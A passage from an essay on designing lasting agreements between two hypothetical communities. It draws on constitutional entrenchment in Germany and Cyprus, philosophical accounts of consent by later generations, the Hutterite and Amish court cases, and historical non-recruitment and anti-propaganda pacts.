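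The theorem depends on indifferent people sometimes voting for change, so it doesn't show that majority rule usually collapses in this way. Gafni also considers members who keep the current rule whenever they are indifferent, and asks which rules survive under every belief the members might share about future votes. These include dictatorship, decisions by a majority of three fixed members, and arrangements in which one member has a veto but needs a partner to approve anything. All of them concentrate power. But if a rule only has to survive under at least one shared belief, every ordinary weighted voting rule does. Members who look ahead may also reject a first change because they foresee the second, and in computer tests on groups of four and five members this made additional rules stable.

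Gafni's motivating case is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members vote through software that carries out the result automatically. An AI enforcer that accepted every valid vote would work similarly, and would install Ada as dictator if the members validly voted for it. The Gardeners should therefore make equal voting harder to amend than the terms of the deal. Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule is enough, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers may be able to make it ineffective. That danger would be smaller if no faction could cut off the enforcer's money or staff.

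### What Germany and Cyprus put beyond amendment

In 1669, the philosopher John Locke wrote a constitution for Carolina that banned all amendments and was supposed to last forever, but it failed, as Albert recounts in The Sun. Some modern constitutions ban amendments only to particular clauses. *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* found no support in 37 countries for the plausible idea that constitutions protect more subjects this way when the ordinary amendment procedure is easy.

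Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, allows most amendments if two-thirds of each legislative chamber agrees. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into federal states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters remembered that in 1933, with many opponents under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament had used a two-thirds vote to let Hitler's government make laws on its own.

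Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects principles and leaves most of the details open. Germany must have federal states, for example, but their number and borders can change. Three merged into one in 1952, and five more joined at reunification in 1990. Germans have amended the Basic Law more than sixty times without removing its protected core. Even that core isn't strictly permanent, because Article 146 provides for the Basic Law to lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

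Cyprus tried to make specific quotas permanent in its 1960 constitution, which followed an agreement that Greece and Turkey had negotiated in Zurich the year before. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 percent of the population but received 30 percent of parliamentary seats and civil service posts, and 40 percent of army posts. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed a majority of each community's deputies. Article 182 made these "basic articles" unamendable, even if everyone agreed to change them. Two-thirds of each community's deputies could amend the other articles.

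The communities soon deadlocked over taxes, the army and separate town councils. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed thirteen changes, which would have abolished the vetoes and allocated public posts in proportion to population. Turkey rejected them, and fighting between the communities broke out in December. Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government, though the two sides still dispute whether they left or were driven out.

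The ban was one of several causes. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and outsiders had written the main terms. Turkish Cypriots would probably have refused Makarios's changes under any rule that required their consent. But under the ban, even a compromise acceptable to both communities would have been unlawful, so reformers who wanted to change one ratio had to attack the whole settlement.

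Giving the Gardeners and the Builders a veto each would protect their shares nearly as well as a ban on changing them, and would still allow changes that both communities wanted. A ban is more useful for protecting people whom neither majority represents, such as dissenting members or a small third community. Germany's unamendable protection of human dignity protects such people, but Cyprus's unamendable job quotas do not. The best argument for banning changes to shares as well is that a community with the power to give up its protection can be threatened until it does. The signatories could guard against this by requiring two votes in each community, ten years apart, before anyone could reduce a guaranteed minimum.

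### Change without amendment

People often soften rigid rules without changing the text, most commonly by reinterpreting it. From 1937, the US Supreme Court upheld federal economic laws of a kind it had recently struck down, although nobody had amended the relevant clauses. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the maintenance of armed forces, but governments have long read it as allowing forces for self-defence. In 2014 the cabinet extended that reading to allow some defence of allies.

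Vague wording can make amendment unnecessary. *Amending the Constitution*, an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, attributes the lack of amendments to Japan's constitution to a text that is specific about rights but vague about institutions, which lets politicians change much of how the government works by passing ordinary laws.

Officials can also let a constitutional power fade through disuse, without having to win a vote to repeal it. Canada's constitution still lets the federal government annul provincial laws, but the government last did so in 1943, and using the power now would cause an uproar.

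Courts sometimes go further in an emergency. In 1964, after the Turkish Cypriot judges' participation had broken down, the Supreme Court of Cyprus upheld a law that reorganised the courts without the approval the constitution required. It relied on necessity, reasoning that the state had to keep functioning. Cyprus still uses the 1960 constitution, including its unamendable articles, but those articles no longer divide power between the communities, and the parliamentary seats reserved for Turkish Cypriots remain empty.

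Contiades and Fotiadou think it is far from clear whether harder amendment procedures push change into these informal routes, and British self-restraint shows that a country can resist change without a formal barrier. But where informal routes exist, a rule binds people less firmly than its written amendment threshold suggests.

An automated enforcer that kept to the founders' interpretation would close those routes. It would keep enforcing terms that human officials might let lapse out of fatigue or embarrassment, so a power unused for eighty years would still have full force. Suppose human officials would quietly stop enforcing the deal once 55 percent of members opposed it, in year 25 of the earlier example. Under the same two-thirds rule, an automated enforcer would continue until year 37. To give later members as much freedom as they would have had with human officials, the signatories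 would need to lower the amendment threshold to 55 percent.

They could also write terms that allow some informal change. A minor duty could lapse if nobody invoked it for twenty years, although each side might then invoke duties it didn't care about to stop them from lapsing. The terms could also let a joint panel approve new interpretations if its Gardeners and Builders both agreed. The two groups could then update a rule about forest patrols without reopening the 600–400 split.

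Closing the informal routes would sometimes protect the weaker side. An enforcer in Cyprus could have stopped either community from taking over institutions they were supposed to share. But it would also have kept blocking the taxes they couldn't agree on, and it would have refused to apply a new ratio for the civil service even if both communities had agreed to one.

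## Members born after the deal: consent and exit

An enforcer that kept to the founders' interpretation would apply it to people who never agreed to the deal. Suppose Ruth is born to Builder parents twenty years after the signing. At forty, she belongs to a community of 550 people with 400 units, and she thinks the split is unfair. She never signed the terms, so if they bind her, it must be for some other reason.

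### Whether staying counts as agreeing

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke claims that only a person's own consent can place them under political power. A father's promise binds him but not his children, who are as free as he was once they come of age. But he can attach conditions to the land he leaves them, so a son who wants to inherit it has to accept the government that comes with it. Locke thinks people overlook this consent because each person gives it separately, when they come of age.

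Locke holds that anyone who owns land under a government, lodges there for a week or travels on its highway tacitly consents to obey it. The obligation ends when the person stops enjoying the benefit. Someone who has consented only tacitly may give up their land and join another commonwealth, or found a new one on unowned land, but someone who has expressly agreed to be a member may not. On this view, the first Builders were committed for life, but Ruth owes obedience only while she uses what the deal provides.

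David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying implies consent only when people believe they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't freely leave the country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board.

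Hume thought the best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. An adult who reads the deal and then joins the Builders is in much the same position. Suppose the 550 Builders in year 60 include 10 signatories, 200 such converts and 340 people born into the community. Even if every convert's consent is genuine, fewer than four in ten Builders have agreed to the terms.

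Hume thought stability required newcomers mostly to follow the existing arrangements of government and change them gradually, because human generations overlap. If one generation left as the next arrived, as with silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own constitution. His argument gives Ruth a reason to respect some settled division, because reopening it for every new adult would mean permanent conflict. It gives her much less reason to accept a 600–400 split forever if the communities could change it peacefully.

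### Accepting benefits and fair terms

Ruth has also benefited from sixty years of peace. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme should carry their share of its burdens. Robert Nozick objected with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person's neighbours set up a public address system, and each of the other 364 adults spends a day running it. The person enjoys listening from the window, but Nozick denies that this obliges them to give up a day when their turn comes.

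A. John Simmons later distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Ruth receives peace whether she wants it or not. If she asks for a house on the Builders' land, she accepts a benefit, and it seems fair to expect her to follow the rules that make the house possible. But accepting the house doesn't show that she must also accept a permanent limit of 400 units on everything her community may ever use.

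Another possible ground for binding Ruth is that she would have agreed to the terms if asked fairly. Suppose she had to judge them without knowing which community she would belong to in year 60, when 45 percent of people are Gardeners and 55 percent are Builders. If value again grows with the square root of a community's share, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Average value to someone who doesn't know her side |
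|---|---|
| Fight at signing, with 60–40 odds | 49 |
| Gardeners 990, Builders 10 | 50 |
| Gardeners 0, Builders 1,000 | 55 |
| Gardeners 600, Builders 400 | 70 |
| Gardeners 450, Builders 550 | 71 |

She would accept the actual deal over a fight, but she would also accept a split that gave either community almost everything. Because this test approves nearly every split, it does little to justify the actual one. If the test is instead which split she would choose, she would give the Gardeners about 401 units, though 600 would be hardly worse. That ranking also assumes she would care equally about either community's aims once she belonged to it.

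Ronald Dworkin raised the more basic objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The fact that Ruth would have accepted the terms may be evidence that they are fair, but it can't make them partly her own responsibility, as her actual agreement would have.

### Keeping a child's options open

Whether Ruth can refuse the deal at forty depends partly on how the Builders raised her. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which they can't exercise yet but which adults can violate in advance. For example, an infant can't walk down a street, but someone who destroyed the infant's legs would violate a right the later adult would have had. Parents should similarly keep a child's main options open until the child can choose among them.

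In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) uses the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) as a test case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The Amish live apart from modern society, and the fathers believed high school would expose their children to worldly values and endanger the whole family's salvation. The Supreme Court ruled in the fathers' favour.

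Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. The majority was too quick to dismiss this as speculative. It saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and it thought their work habits would be welcome anywhere. Justice White voted with the majority but pointed to testimony that many children leave. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, cited a departure rate of 30 percent in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere. Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children in 1968, so at those rates roughly 77 to 128 of them would leave.

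Douglas argued that the case put the children's futures at risk and that the courts should have asked them what they wanted. Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself opposed high school on religious grounds, so he agreed with the decision about her father. He dissented from the decision about the other two fathers because nobody had asked their children. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that the parents were overruling their children.

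Asking Frieda what she wants protects the views she has at 15. Feinberg's right to an open future also protects the adult she will become, who might want to be a doctor but can't be asked yet. A community that relied on asking its teenagers could respect all their answers and still leave them with few choices at thirty.

But schooling can close options too. The majority thought that two more years of compulsory school would influence, and perhaps determine, a child's religious future. An expert on Amish society testified that the extra schooling could eventually destroy the Amish community, after which nobody could choose to grow up in it. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued more generally that no upbringing keeps every option open. Time spent on one pursuit can't be spent on others, and a child who samples many religions won't know what it is like to grow up inside one.

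Millum goes further in *No right to an open future* and finds no compelling argument for a distinct right to an open future. The sound claims made in its name rest on children's interests or on other rights that few people dispute. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* finds no consensus on how genetic selection might threaten such a right.

The signatories could avoid most of this dispute by ensuring that every child learns enough to earn a living elsewhere, meets people from outside the community and knows what the deal requires. The Amish already let young people decide whether to take on the church's heavy obligations, which begin only with baptism in late adolescence. The Builders could likewise ask each young adult to read the terms and decide whether to join. But Ruth's decision would mean little if she would lose her home by refusing.

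### Whether freedom to leave is enough

Chandran Kukathas, whose view about repugnant ends Schliesser borrowed, thinks a community's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), he argues that a community should be free to live by its own rules, even illiberal ones, as long as members may leave and there is a wider society that will take them in. He thinks members can be free to leave even if they would lose a lot by leaving, since people often have to give up something valuable when they choose.

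Susan Moller Okin replied in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In many religious and cultural groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry early and learn to think of obedience as part of who they are. A woman may also love much of her culture and want to change how it treats her without losing the rest. Her weak prospects outside the group reduce her influence within it, because leaders have little reason to listen to someone they know can't leave.

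Suppose two Builders would each gain 10 from living elsewhere. The first has a trade and could resettle at a cost of 4. The second has spent twenty years raising children in the community, has no qualifications, and would face a cost of 12. Both have the same legal right to leave, but only the first would use it. Giving each of them 1 would change neither decision, while giving the second person 3 would make leaving worthwhile. Help for leavers therefore has to depend on what they need, because equal payments may go mostly to people who would have left anyway.

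Kukathas reasonably worries about who would enforce anything more demanding, because outsiders with the power to make every community treat its members fairly could impose their own values on communities they disliked. That is a good reason for an enforcer to leave most of the Builders' internal rules alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring whether Ruth could afford to leave, which an enforcer can check without judging what Builders believe.

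### Hutterites who left with nothing

Hutterites are a Christian group who live in farming colonies and own no private property. In the 1960s, several members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba joined another church, the Radio Church of God. *La culture juridique des anabaptistes au Canada* (Legault-Laberge, 2019) reports that 24 ministers from other colonies came to reason with them. The ministers asked two of the men whether they would accept shunning until they returned to the Hutterite faith. The colony eventually expelled the converts, who asked the courts to wind up the colony and divide its assets equally among everyone, including themselves.

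They lost at every level. In 1966, a Manitoba court declared that they were no longer members and ordered them to leave the land permanently and hand over any colony property they had. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed. The majority saw the colony as an extension of the church and held that the men had never personally owned any of its property. Justice Pigeon dissented because he regarded the colony as a commercial farm. He also thought that religious freedom included the freedom to change religion, which a church's rules could not take away.

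Esau argues in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that the stakes in these cases are unusually high because Hutterites usually live and work in a colony all their lives. Unless the colony gives them something when they go, they leave with only their skills, while people who lose an ordinary church dispute keep their homes. A colony must follow fair procedures before it expels anyone, but this may not protect members for long. In 1992 the Supreme Court overturned a different colony's expulsions for lack of proper notice, and the colony then gave notice and expelled the same people again.

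The majority had a serious argument. Hutterites accept common ownership when they are baptised as adults, which is much closer to Locke's express consent than anything Ruth has done. A colony might also collapse if anyone who left could take a share of its land and machinery. But the result makes the freedom to leave depend heavily on age. A Hutterite who leaves with nothing at 20 is not much poorer than many other people that age, but one who leaves at 50 gives up the savings from thirty years of work. In practice, an older member who changes religion may have to hide it to avoid that loss.

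### Letting leavers take a portion

The signatories could let anyone who leaves take an equal portion of the community's units. This would change the kind of deal the Gardeners and the Builders had made. Suppose the Gardeners start with 600 members and a fixed share of 600 units, and 150 of them become Builders. The table shows how the result depends on what those 150 may take with them.

| Each leaver takes | Gardeners' units | Builders' units |
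|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 |
| 0.1 units to resettle, spent on personal needs | 585 | 400 |
| Half an equal portion | 520 | 480 |
| An equal portion | 450 | 550 |

The last row is the same as the result of full indexing. The deal's wording still fixes the Gardeners' share, but the share now changes with membership whenever someone switches sides. Births and deaths don't have this effect, because nobody takes any of the share to the other side.

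If those births and deaths have already left the communities with unequal shares per member, portable shares can reward recruitment more than indexing does. If 450 Gardeners hold 600 units and 550 Builders hold 400, a Gardener who switches brings the Builders 1.33 units, while a Builder who switches brings the Gardeners 0.73. If one person moves in each direction, neither community changes size, but the Builders gain about 0.6 units.

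People could also join a community just to leave with a portion. If 100 newcomers joined the original 600 Gardeners, an equal portion would fall to about 0.86 units, and the newcomers could leave with almost 86 units in total. Making people earn their portion over twenty years would mostly prevent this, since the same newcomers would take only about 4 units in total if they left after one year. This rule would also suit the Hutterite of 50 better than the Hutterite of 20. People who missed the Alaska cut-off date would gain nothing from it unless they had first received shares.

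The resettlement payment in the second row looks better for most purposes. It would cover housing and training, and people who needed more would get more. Leavers could not hand it to their new community. At an average of 0.1 units each, 150 departures would cost the Gardeners 15 units and give the Builders nothing. The Gardeners could keep their forests, and nobody would have to stay just to have somewhere to live.

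Groups that leave together have a stronger claim to a share of the property, because they may want to continue the same way of life elsewhere. Legault-Laberge describes an Alberta case, reported in 1921, about two Hutterite colonies from South Dakota that had merged when they moved to Canada. Members of one wanted their own colony back, and the court agreed to divide the property. The judge noted that no individual Hutterite would own any of it, and that people who left the church altogether "would go out empty handed".

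Something similar happened after a much larger split in the 1990s divided about a hundred colonies in Manitoba almost evenly between two groups. Esau reports that the leaders stopped most of the lawsuits by agreeing to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to membership. American courts refused to decide the same quarrel because they would have had to settle a religious question. Portable shares can therefore work, at least when both groups want to stop fighting.

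A community whose values have drifted also needs a rule for deciding which members count as having left. Canadian courts usually look at the terms on which a church holds its property. If those terms tie the property to a particular doctrine, the members who have changed their views lose it, even if they are the majority. In an 1867 case, an Ontario judge suggested that a large majority could not keep church land against even one member who kept to the original terms.

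Under that rule, if 449 of the 450 later Gardeners wanted houses, the remaining one could keep all 600 units as forest. If the units belonged to the majority instead, that person could lose all of them for still holding the founders' beliefs. Dividing the units in proportion to each side's size would avoid both results, and it would help to give dissenting groups the right to a proportional share before anyone knew which side would be larger.

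### When there is nowhere outside the deal

All these arguments depend on leavers having somewhere to go. Suppose the 1,000 units are everything that either community could reach. Ruth can leave the Builders and join the Gardeners, but the deal would still bind her. If she wants to join neither, every place she could live already belongs to one of them. A Lutheran expelled by a Catholic prince under the Peace of Augsburg could at least look for a Lutheran territory.

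Locke assumed that a person who left could start again on unclaimed land, but none would be left. There would also be no wider society for her to join, as Kukathas assumed there would be. Ruth would be worse off in one respect than the man on Hume's ship, because even the ocean would be owned. Her staying would be no evidence that she agreed, so the case for binding her would have to rest on the deal's fairness and her power to help change it.

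The 50 units that the signatories might hold back for new groups would help only if few people left. They would provide one unit each for 50 people, or a quarter of a unit each for 200. The signatories could instead let each leaver take an equal share, if it went into a common reserve outside both communities. If 100 Gardeners and 100 Builders left in year 60, they would bring about 206 units to the reserve. Neither community would gain units by attracting the other's members, as long as nobody could later transfer the reserve's units to either side.

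Nobody should be able to leave every part of the deal. If Ruth moved to the reserve, she would no longer have to support the Builders' projects, but she would still have a duty not to attack the Gardeners. Hume's argument from stability is enough to justify that duty without her consent, since almost any way of life needs protection from violence.

The limit of 400 units is different, because people with other values could reasonably want another split and no society needs that exact number to survive. If the signatories provide no reserve, they should at least let members vote on the limit once a generation, so that Ruth has a chance to change terms she can't escape.

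## Agreements not to recruit each other's members

When members can leave, each community has a reason to recruit the other's members, and a stronger one if its share depends on how many members it has. The Gardeners and the Builders could agree to a non-recruitment clause, under which neither seeks converts among the other's members. The clause could save both communities a lot of effort, but it would also limit what Ruth heard before she decided where she belonged.

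### What a recruitment contest costs

Economists would call this a contest, in which each side spends resources to win more of a prize. Corchón surveys such models in *The theory of contests*. Many assume that one contestant takes the whole prize, but Dickson notes that contestants can also divide it, which fits competition for members better.

Suppose two equal communities compete for 100 units, and each gets a share in proportion to its spending. If they spend *a* and *b*, the first community nets

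100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*

It should keep spending until one more unit spent brings in only one unit, which happens when 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. If both sides reason this way, each spends 25. They split the prize equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything, so each nets 25. If both kept a ban on recruiting, each would have 50.

The simplest version of the model exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because a community that spends one unit wins everything if its rival spends nothing. Suppose instead that each community attracts some people without trying, as if it had already spent 5 units.

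| | Gardeners net | Builders net |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 50 | 50 |
| Both campaign, spending 20 each | 30 | 30 |
| Only the Gardeners campaign, spending about 12 | 65 | 22 |

If these are yearly figures, the Gardeners gain about 15 a year from a secret campaign until the Builders notice. If the ban then collapses, they lose 20 a year. Over a twenty-year term, a campaign that began at the start would leave them better off only if the Builders took more than about 11 years to notice. Fairly slow detection could therefore be enough to deter a campaign at the start, but either side could still gain by starting late in the term.

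A much more persuasive community might not want a ban. In the original model, if each unit the Builders spent were three times as effective as a Gardener unit, both sides would spend about 19 and the Builders would net 56. If the Builders were more persuasive because they were right, the cases where a ban helped the Gardeners most would also be those where it did the most harm.

The model can't represent this, because it treats persuasion as pure waste. Suppose 60 people would be happier in the other community but would learn this only from a campaign, and each values the move at 1 unit. The two campaigns would cost 50 units and be worth 60 to those people. The communities would still prefer a ban, because they pay for the campaigns and the people who move get the benefit.

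The model also leaves out the value members place on persuading others. A Gardener who wins over a Builder has achieved something she cares about even if no units change hands, and many religions consider spreading the faith a duty.

### Protestant missions in the Philippines

American Protestants began planning missions to the Philippines within weeks of the US Navy's victory at Manila Bay in May 1898. According to *The First Evangelical Church in the Philippines (Part 1)* (2015), the Presbyterians proposed "comity", an arrangement to avoid rivalry between missions, and the interested mission boards agreed to it by the end of the year. James Rodgers, the senior Presbyterian missionary in the Philippines, had seen churches in South America waste people and money by working in the same places.

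In April 1901 the missions formed an Evangelical Union, which set regional boundaries. Cunningham reports that it also recommended a common name, "The Evangelical Church", with the denomination in brackets underneath. Each mission agreed to stay out of the others' territory, and a breach was easy to see because a rival had to send a preacher or open a chapel. In Chile, for instance, a missionary complained that Methodists had opened a chapel two blocks from an existing one.

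The division had lasting effects. Pascual (2003), in *Presbyterian Protestantism in the City and Province of Cebu from 1901-1938*, finds that Presbyterianism became the main form of American Protestantism that people in Cebu encountered before the Second World War. Cunningham notes that Free Methodists who returned to the Philippines after the war still looked for comity arrangements.

The missions seem to have relied mostly on goodwill, and they had unusually little to fight over. They agreed on most doctrine, and plenty of territory was unclaimed. They also made no promise to leave Catholics alone, although most Filipinos were Catholic. The missions divided up potential converts without asking them, and their pact could not stop converts from founding their own churches, as the Filipino Methodist Nicolás Zamora did in 1909.

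### Catholics and Orthodox at Balamand

From the sixteenth century, groups of Eastern Christians entered into communion with Rome while keeping their own forms of worship. Orthodox churches resented this method of seeking unity, which they call uniatism. Communist governments later suppressed many of these Eastern Catholic churches. A *Communiqué* (2023) reports that disputes over members, buildings and parishes followed when the churches re-emerged, and that the Orthodox saw the revival as proselytism, or seeking converts from another faith.

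In June 1993 the Joint International Commission for Theological Dialogue, a Catholic–Orthodox body, met at Balamand in Lebanon and rejected uniatism as a method of union. *Uniatism, Method of Union of the Past* (1993) declared that Catholic pastoral work no longer aimed to bring Orthodox believers into the Catholic Church. Neither church was to attract the other's members with promises of education or material benefits. Catholic bishops were to consult their Orthodox counterparts before creating new structures in traditionally Orthodox regions.

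Under the statement, individuals could still change churches if they decided to without outside pressure, and the Eastern Catholic churches kept their right to exist. Churches could therefore disagree about whether a new Catholic parish served existing Catholics or recruited Orthodox believers. The commission proposed that churches tell each other about their projects and take disputes to joint local commissions, then to higher ones. It preferred this to involving the civil authorities.

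The commission could only recommend these rules. CNEWA's *Balamand and Beyond* lists six Orthodox churches that were absent, including those of Greece and Serbia. The commission didn't meet in full again until July 2000, near Baltimore, where the two sides still disagreed about uniatism. The Balamand rules may have calmed some local disputes but did not provide the fresh start the commission had hoped for.

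### A university in Jerusalem

In 1984 Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, began building a study centre on Mount Scopus in Jerusalem. Israel's chief rabbis warned that its real purpose was to convert Jews. JTA's *Agreement Reached on Proposed Mormon Education Center* reports that the university's president, Jeffrey Holland, promised the mayor in writing that the centre would do no missionary work.

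Israeli officials made a ban on proselytizing a condition of the lease for BYU's study center in Jerusalem. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2022), Latter-day Saint leaders debated this at length in July 1985, partly because the church had never signed such a promise. Church News' *49-year lease is signed by BYU for study center in Jerusalem* reports that the Israeli cabinet approved the 49-year lease in 1988 by 11 votes to 4. Deseret News' *BYU leases Israel center for 49 years* says the cabinet's revisions strengthened the ban.

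The BYU Jerusalem Center's *Non-Proselyting Agreement* is much broader than Israeli law was. Under the agreement, people promise not to distribute church materials, invite outsiders to services, or even answer questions about the church from people who live in or are visiting the Holy Land. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Cabinet OKs Mormons’ Bid for University Branch in Jerusalem* describes a 1981 Israeli law against offering people incentives to change religion.

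A broad ban is clear, since nobody has to judge whether a student was explaining her beliefs or promoting them, but it doesn't make private conversations easier to detect. Israel could rely partly on the church's reputation. Ensign's *BYU President Defends School's Jerusalem Center* (1985) quotes a council's telegram vouching for the church's promises and citing a century of friendship between Jews and Latter-day Saints in the Salt Lake Valley. BYU had also put an expensive building on state-owned land, under a lease that contained the ban, and critics were watching for any breach. The Los Angeles Times reported that the centre had kept a low profile since opening.

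The lease runs until 2037, long after most of its negotiators will have retired. But the university asks each new participant to agree to the ban, so it doesn't rely only on an earlier generation's promise. The Gardeners and the Builders could do the same with their recruiters.

### Propaganda and the Anglo-Soviet trade agreement

States have made similar promises about political ideas. In March 1921 Britain and Soviet Russia agreed to resume trade on the condition that neither conducted "official propaganda" outside its own borders, directly or indirectly, against the other's institutions. According to the text in the British government's *Index to Treaty Series 1921* (1922), the ban also covered helping or encouraging anyone else's propaganda abroad. If one side broke the terms, the other could end the agreement only after giving the offending side a reasonable chance to explain or remedy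 the breach.

Britain looked for breaches by intercepting messages between Moscow and its envoys. In May 1923 the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, quoted some of them in an ultimatum, which was printed in *Correspondence between His Majesty’s Government and the Soviet Government* (1923). One message concerned 3,000 roubles and ten boxes of cartridges for Waziristan, on India's frontier. Curzon also alleged that the Soviet finance commissar had helped allot £200,000 to the British and Indian communist parties. He gave Moscow ten days to comply with his demands, which also covered seized trawlers and compensation for British subjects.

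In the British government's *Reply of Soviet Government to His Majesty's Government* (1923), Moscow called the quotations a mixture of invention and manipulated telegrams. It said someone unconnected with the Soviet government had helped Waziristan, and denied responsibility for the Third International, the Moscow-based organisation of communist parties. It also accused British agents of working against Soviet interests in the Caucasus and Central Asia, and proposed a conference. Britain refused to hold a conference on whether the propaganda charges were true, according to Time, so no neutral party examined the evidence.

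The threat to trade still had some effect. *Curzon's Ultimatum and Its Impact on the USSR Policy Towards Poland* describes how Moscow released the trawlers and paid compensation. Moscow at first refused to recall its envoys from Afghanistan and Persia, but recalled them in 1924 and 1925. It also gave a new undertaking on propaganda. In July, a British minister was asked whether anything guaranteed that the new Soviet representative in London would keep this undertaking, and he said he knew of no effective guarantee (Hansard (1923)).

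Britain broke off relations in 1927 after police raided the Soviet trade offices in London. Ministers quoted more intercepted telegrams in Parliament to prove a breach, and Moscow switched to ciphers that Britain couldn't read, which made later breaches harder to detect. A later clause, published by the British government (1930), covered organisations that either government controlled indirectly or helped to fund. This closed one loophole in the wording, but Britain would still have had to trace the money.

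### Ordinary witness and improper pressure

A month before the Balamand statement, the European Court of Human Rights considered when persuasion becomes improper in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis was a Jehovah's Witness whom Greek police had arrested more than sixty times. In March 1986 he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki in Crete and talked about religion for 10 or 15 minutes. Her husband, who sang at the local Orthodox church, told the police.

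Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". A court sentenced Kokkinakis to four months in prison, which an appeal court reduced to three and converted into a fine. The appeal judges thought he had interpreted scripture so skilfully that Mrs Kyriakaki couldn't challenge him. She testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

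The European court decided by six votes to three that the conviction had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. That freedom includes trying to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the right to change religion could become a "dead letter". The judges distinguished bearing witness from improper proselytism, which might involve offering material or social advantages, pressing people in distress, or using violence or brainwashing. They did not give a general definition of "improper". The Greek courts had repeated the words of the law without showing that Kokkinakis had used improper means.

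A ban on exploiting inexperience is particularly dangerous because it could apply to anyone who wins an argument with a less informed person. By Kokkinakis's count, which the government didn't dispute, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208. A vague ban can therefore make life difficult for a minority even when most arrests don't lead to convictions. The law formally protected every religion, but the government could give no example of a prosecution on behalf of any except the Orthodox Church.

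Power over the listener is a better sign of improper pressure. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Greece could punish air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, who might find it hard to end the conversation. It found that Greece was not justified in punishing the officers for approaching civilians, because nothing showed that the officers had put improper pressure on those civilians.

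### What a ban takes from the people it covers

In *Kokkinakis*, Judge Martens wrote the strongest argument against bans. He thought states should presume that adults can decide their own fate. He also argued that because a state must be neutral between religions, it has no standard for calling some persuasion improper and no reason to value the freedom to be left alone above the freedom to persuade. Judge Pettiti would have allowed limits on coercion and manipulation, but thought ordinary law could deal with most abuses.

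Three judges disagreed. Judge Valticos argued that religious freedom protects a person's own faith and gives no right to attack someone else's. He worried most about systematic campaigning by practised recruiters. Judges Foighel and Loizou thought that people teaching a religion must do so openly, without tricking their way into someone's home or using psychological techniques to dominate their mind. A short doorstep conversation that changed nothing gave little reason for these worries. They would be more serious if AI systems, which have already shifted people's opinions in experiments, approached every Gardener for years.

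Martens's point about neutrality is weaker against a voluntary clause, since the Gardeners would be limiting their own campaigns and not judging anyone's religion. But the clause would also affect people who wanted to hear those campaigns. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end similar agreements not to cold-call each other's staff, because the agreements reduced competition for workers. Ruth could likewise lose the chance to hear about a better life, and the Builders would have less reason to treat her well if nobody else was trying to recruit her.

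A clause can reduce this harm by restricting only recruiters. Ruth could still read Gardener books, ask Gardeners questions and join them, much as the Balamand statement let believers choose their church. BYU's pledge leaves listeners less free, since it forbids even answering their questions. Either way, people who have never heard of an alternative won't know to ask about it, so Ruth's schooling would matter more under a recruiting ban.

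A ban could also stop communities from learning that they are wrong. The Quaker Anthony Benezet's writing against the slave trade influenced John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who published his own attack on slavery in 1774 but didn't become a Quaker. A clause against seeking converts would have allowed Benezet's writing, but one modelled on the Anglo-Soviet ban on propaganda might have suppressed it. If the Gardeners and the Builders agree to a ban, it should therefore cover only attempts to make people switch communities, not criticism of each other's values.

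People may also listen more willingly when they don't fear that every conversation is an attempt to convert them. Participants at Balamand hoped for this, among other things, though the long gap before the next full meeting is not encouraging. An expiry date would limit the harm if a ban on recruiting turned out to protect a mistake.

### Narrower bans that someone could check

A narrower clause would leave open persuasion alone and ban particular methods. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

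| Ban on | Evidence of a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements to switch | Payments, contracts, the recruit's account | Ordinary charity can look similar |
| Hiding whom a recruiter represents | Recordings, test conversations | Volunteers may act on their own |
| False claims | The message, compared with the facts | Nobody neutral can judge moral or religious claims |
| Recruiting people under one's authority | Records of rank or employment | Informal power leaves no record |
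| Automated campaigns | System logs, surveys of members | Others can run similar systems in private |

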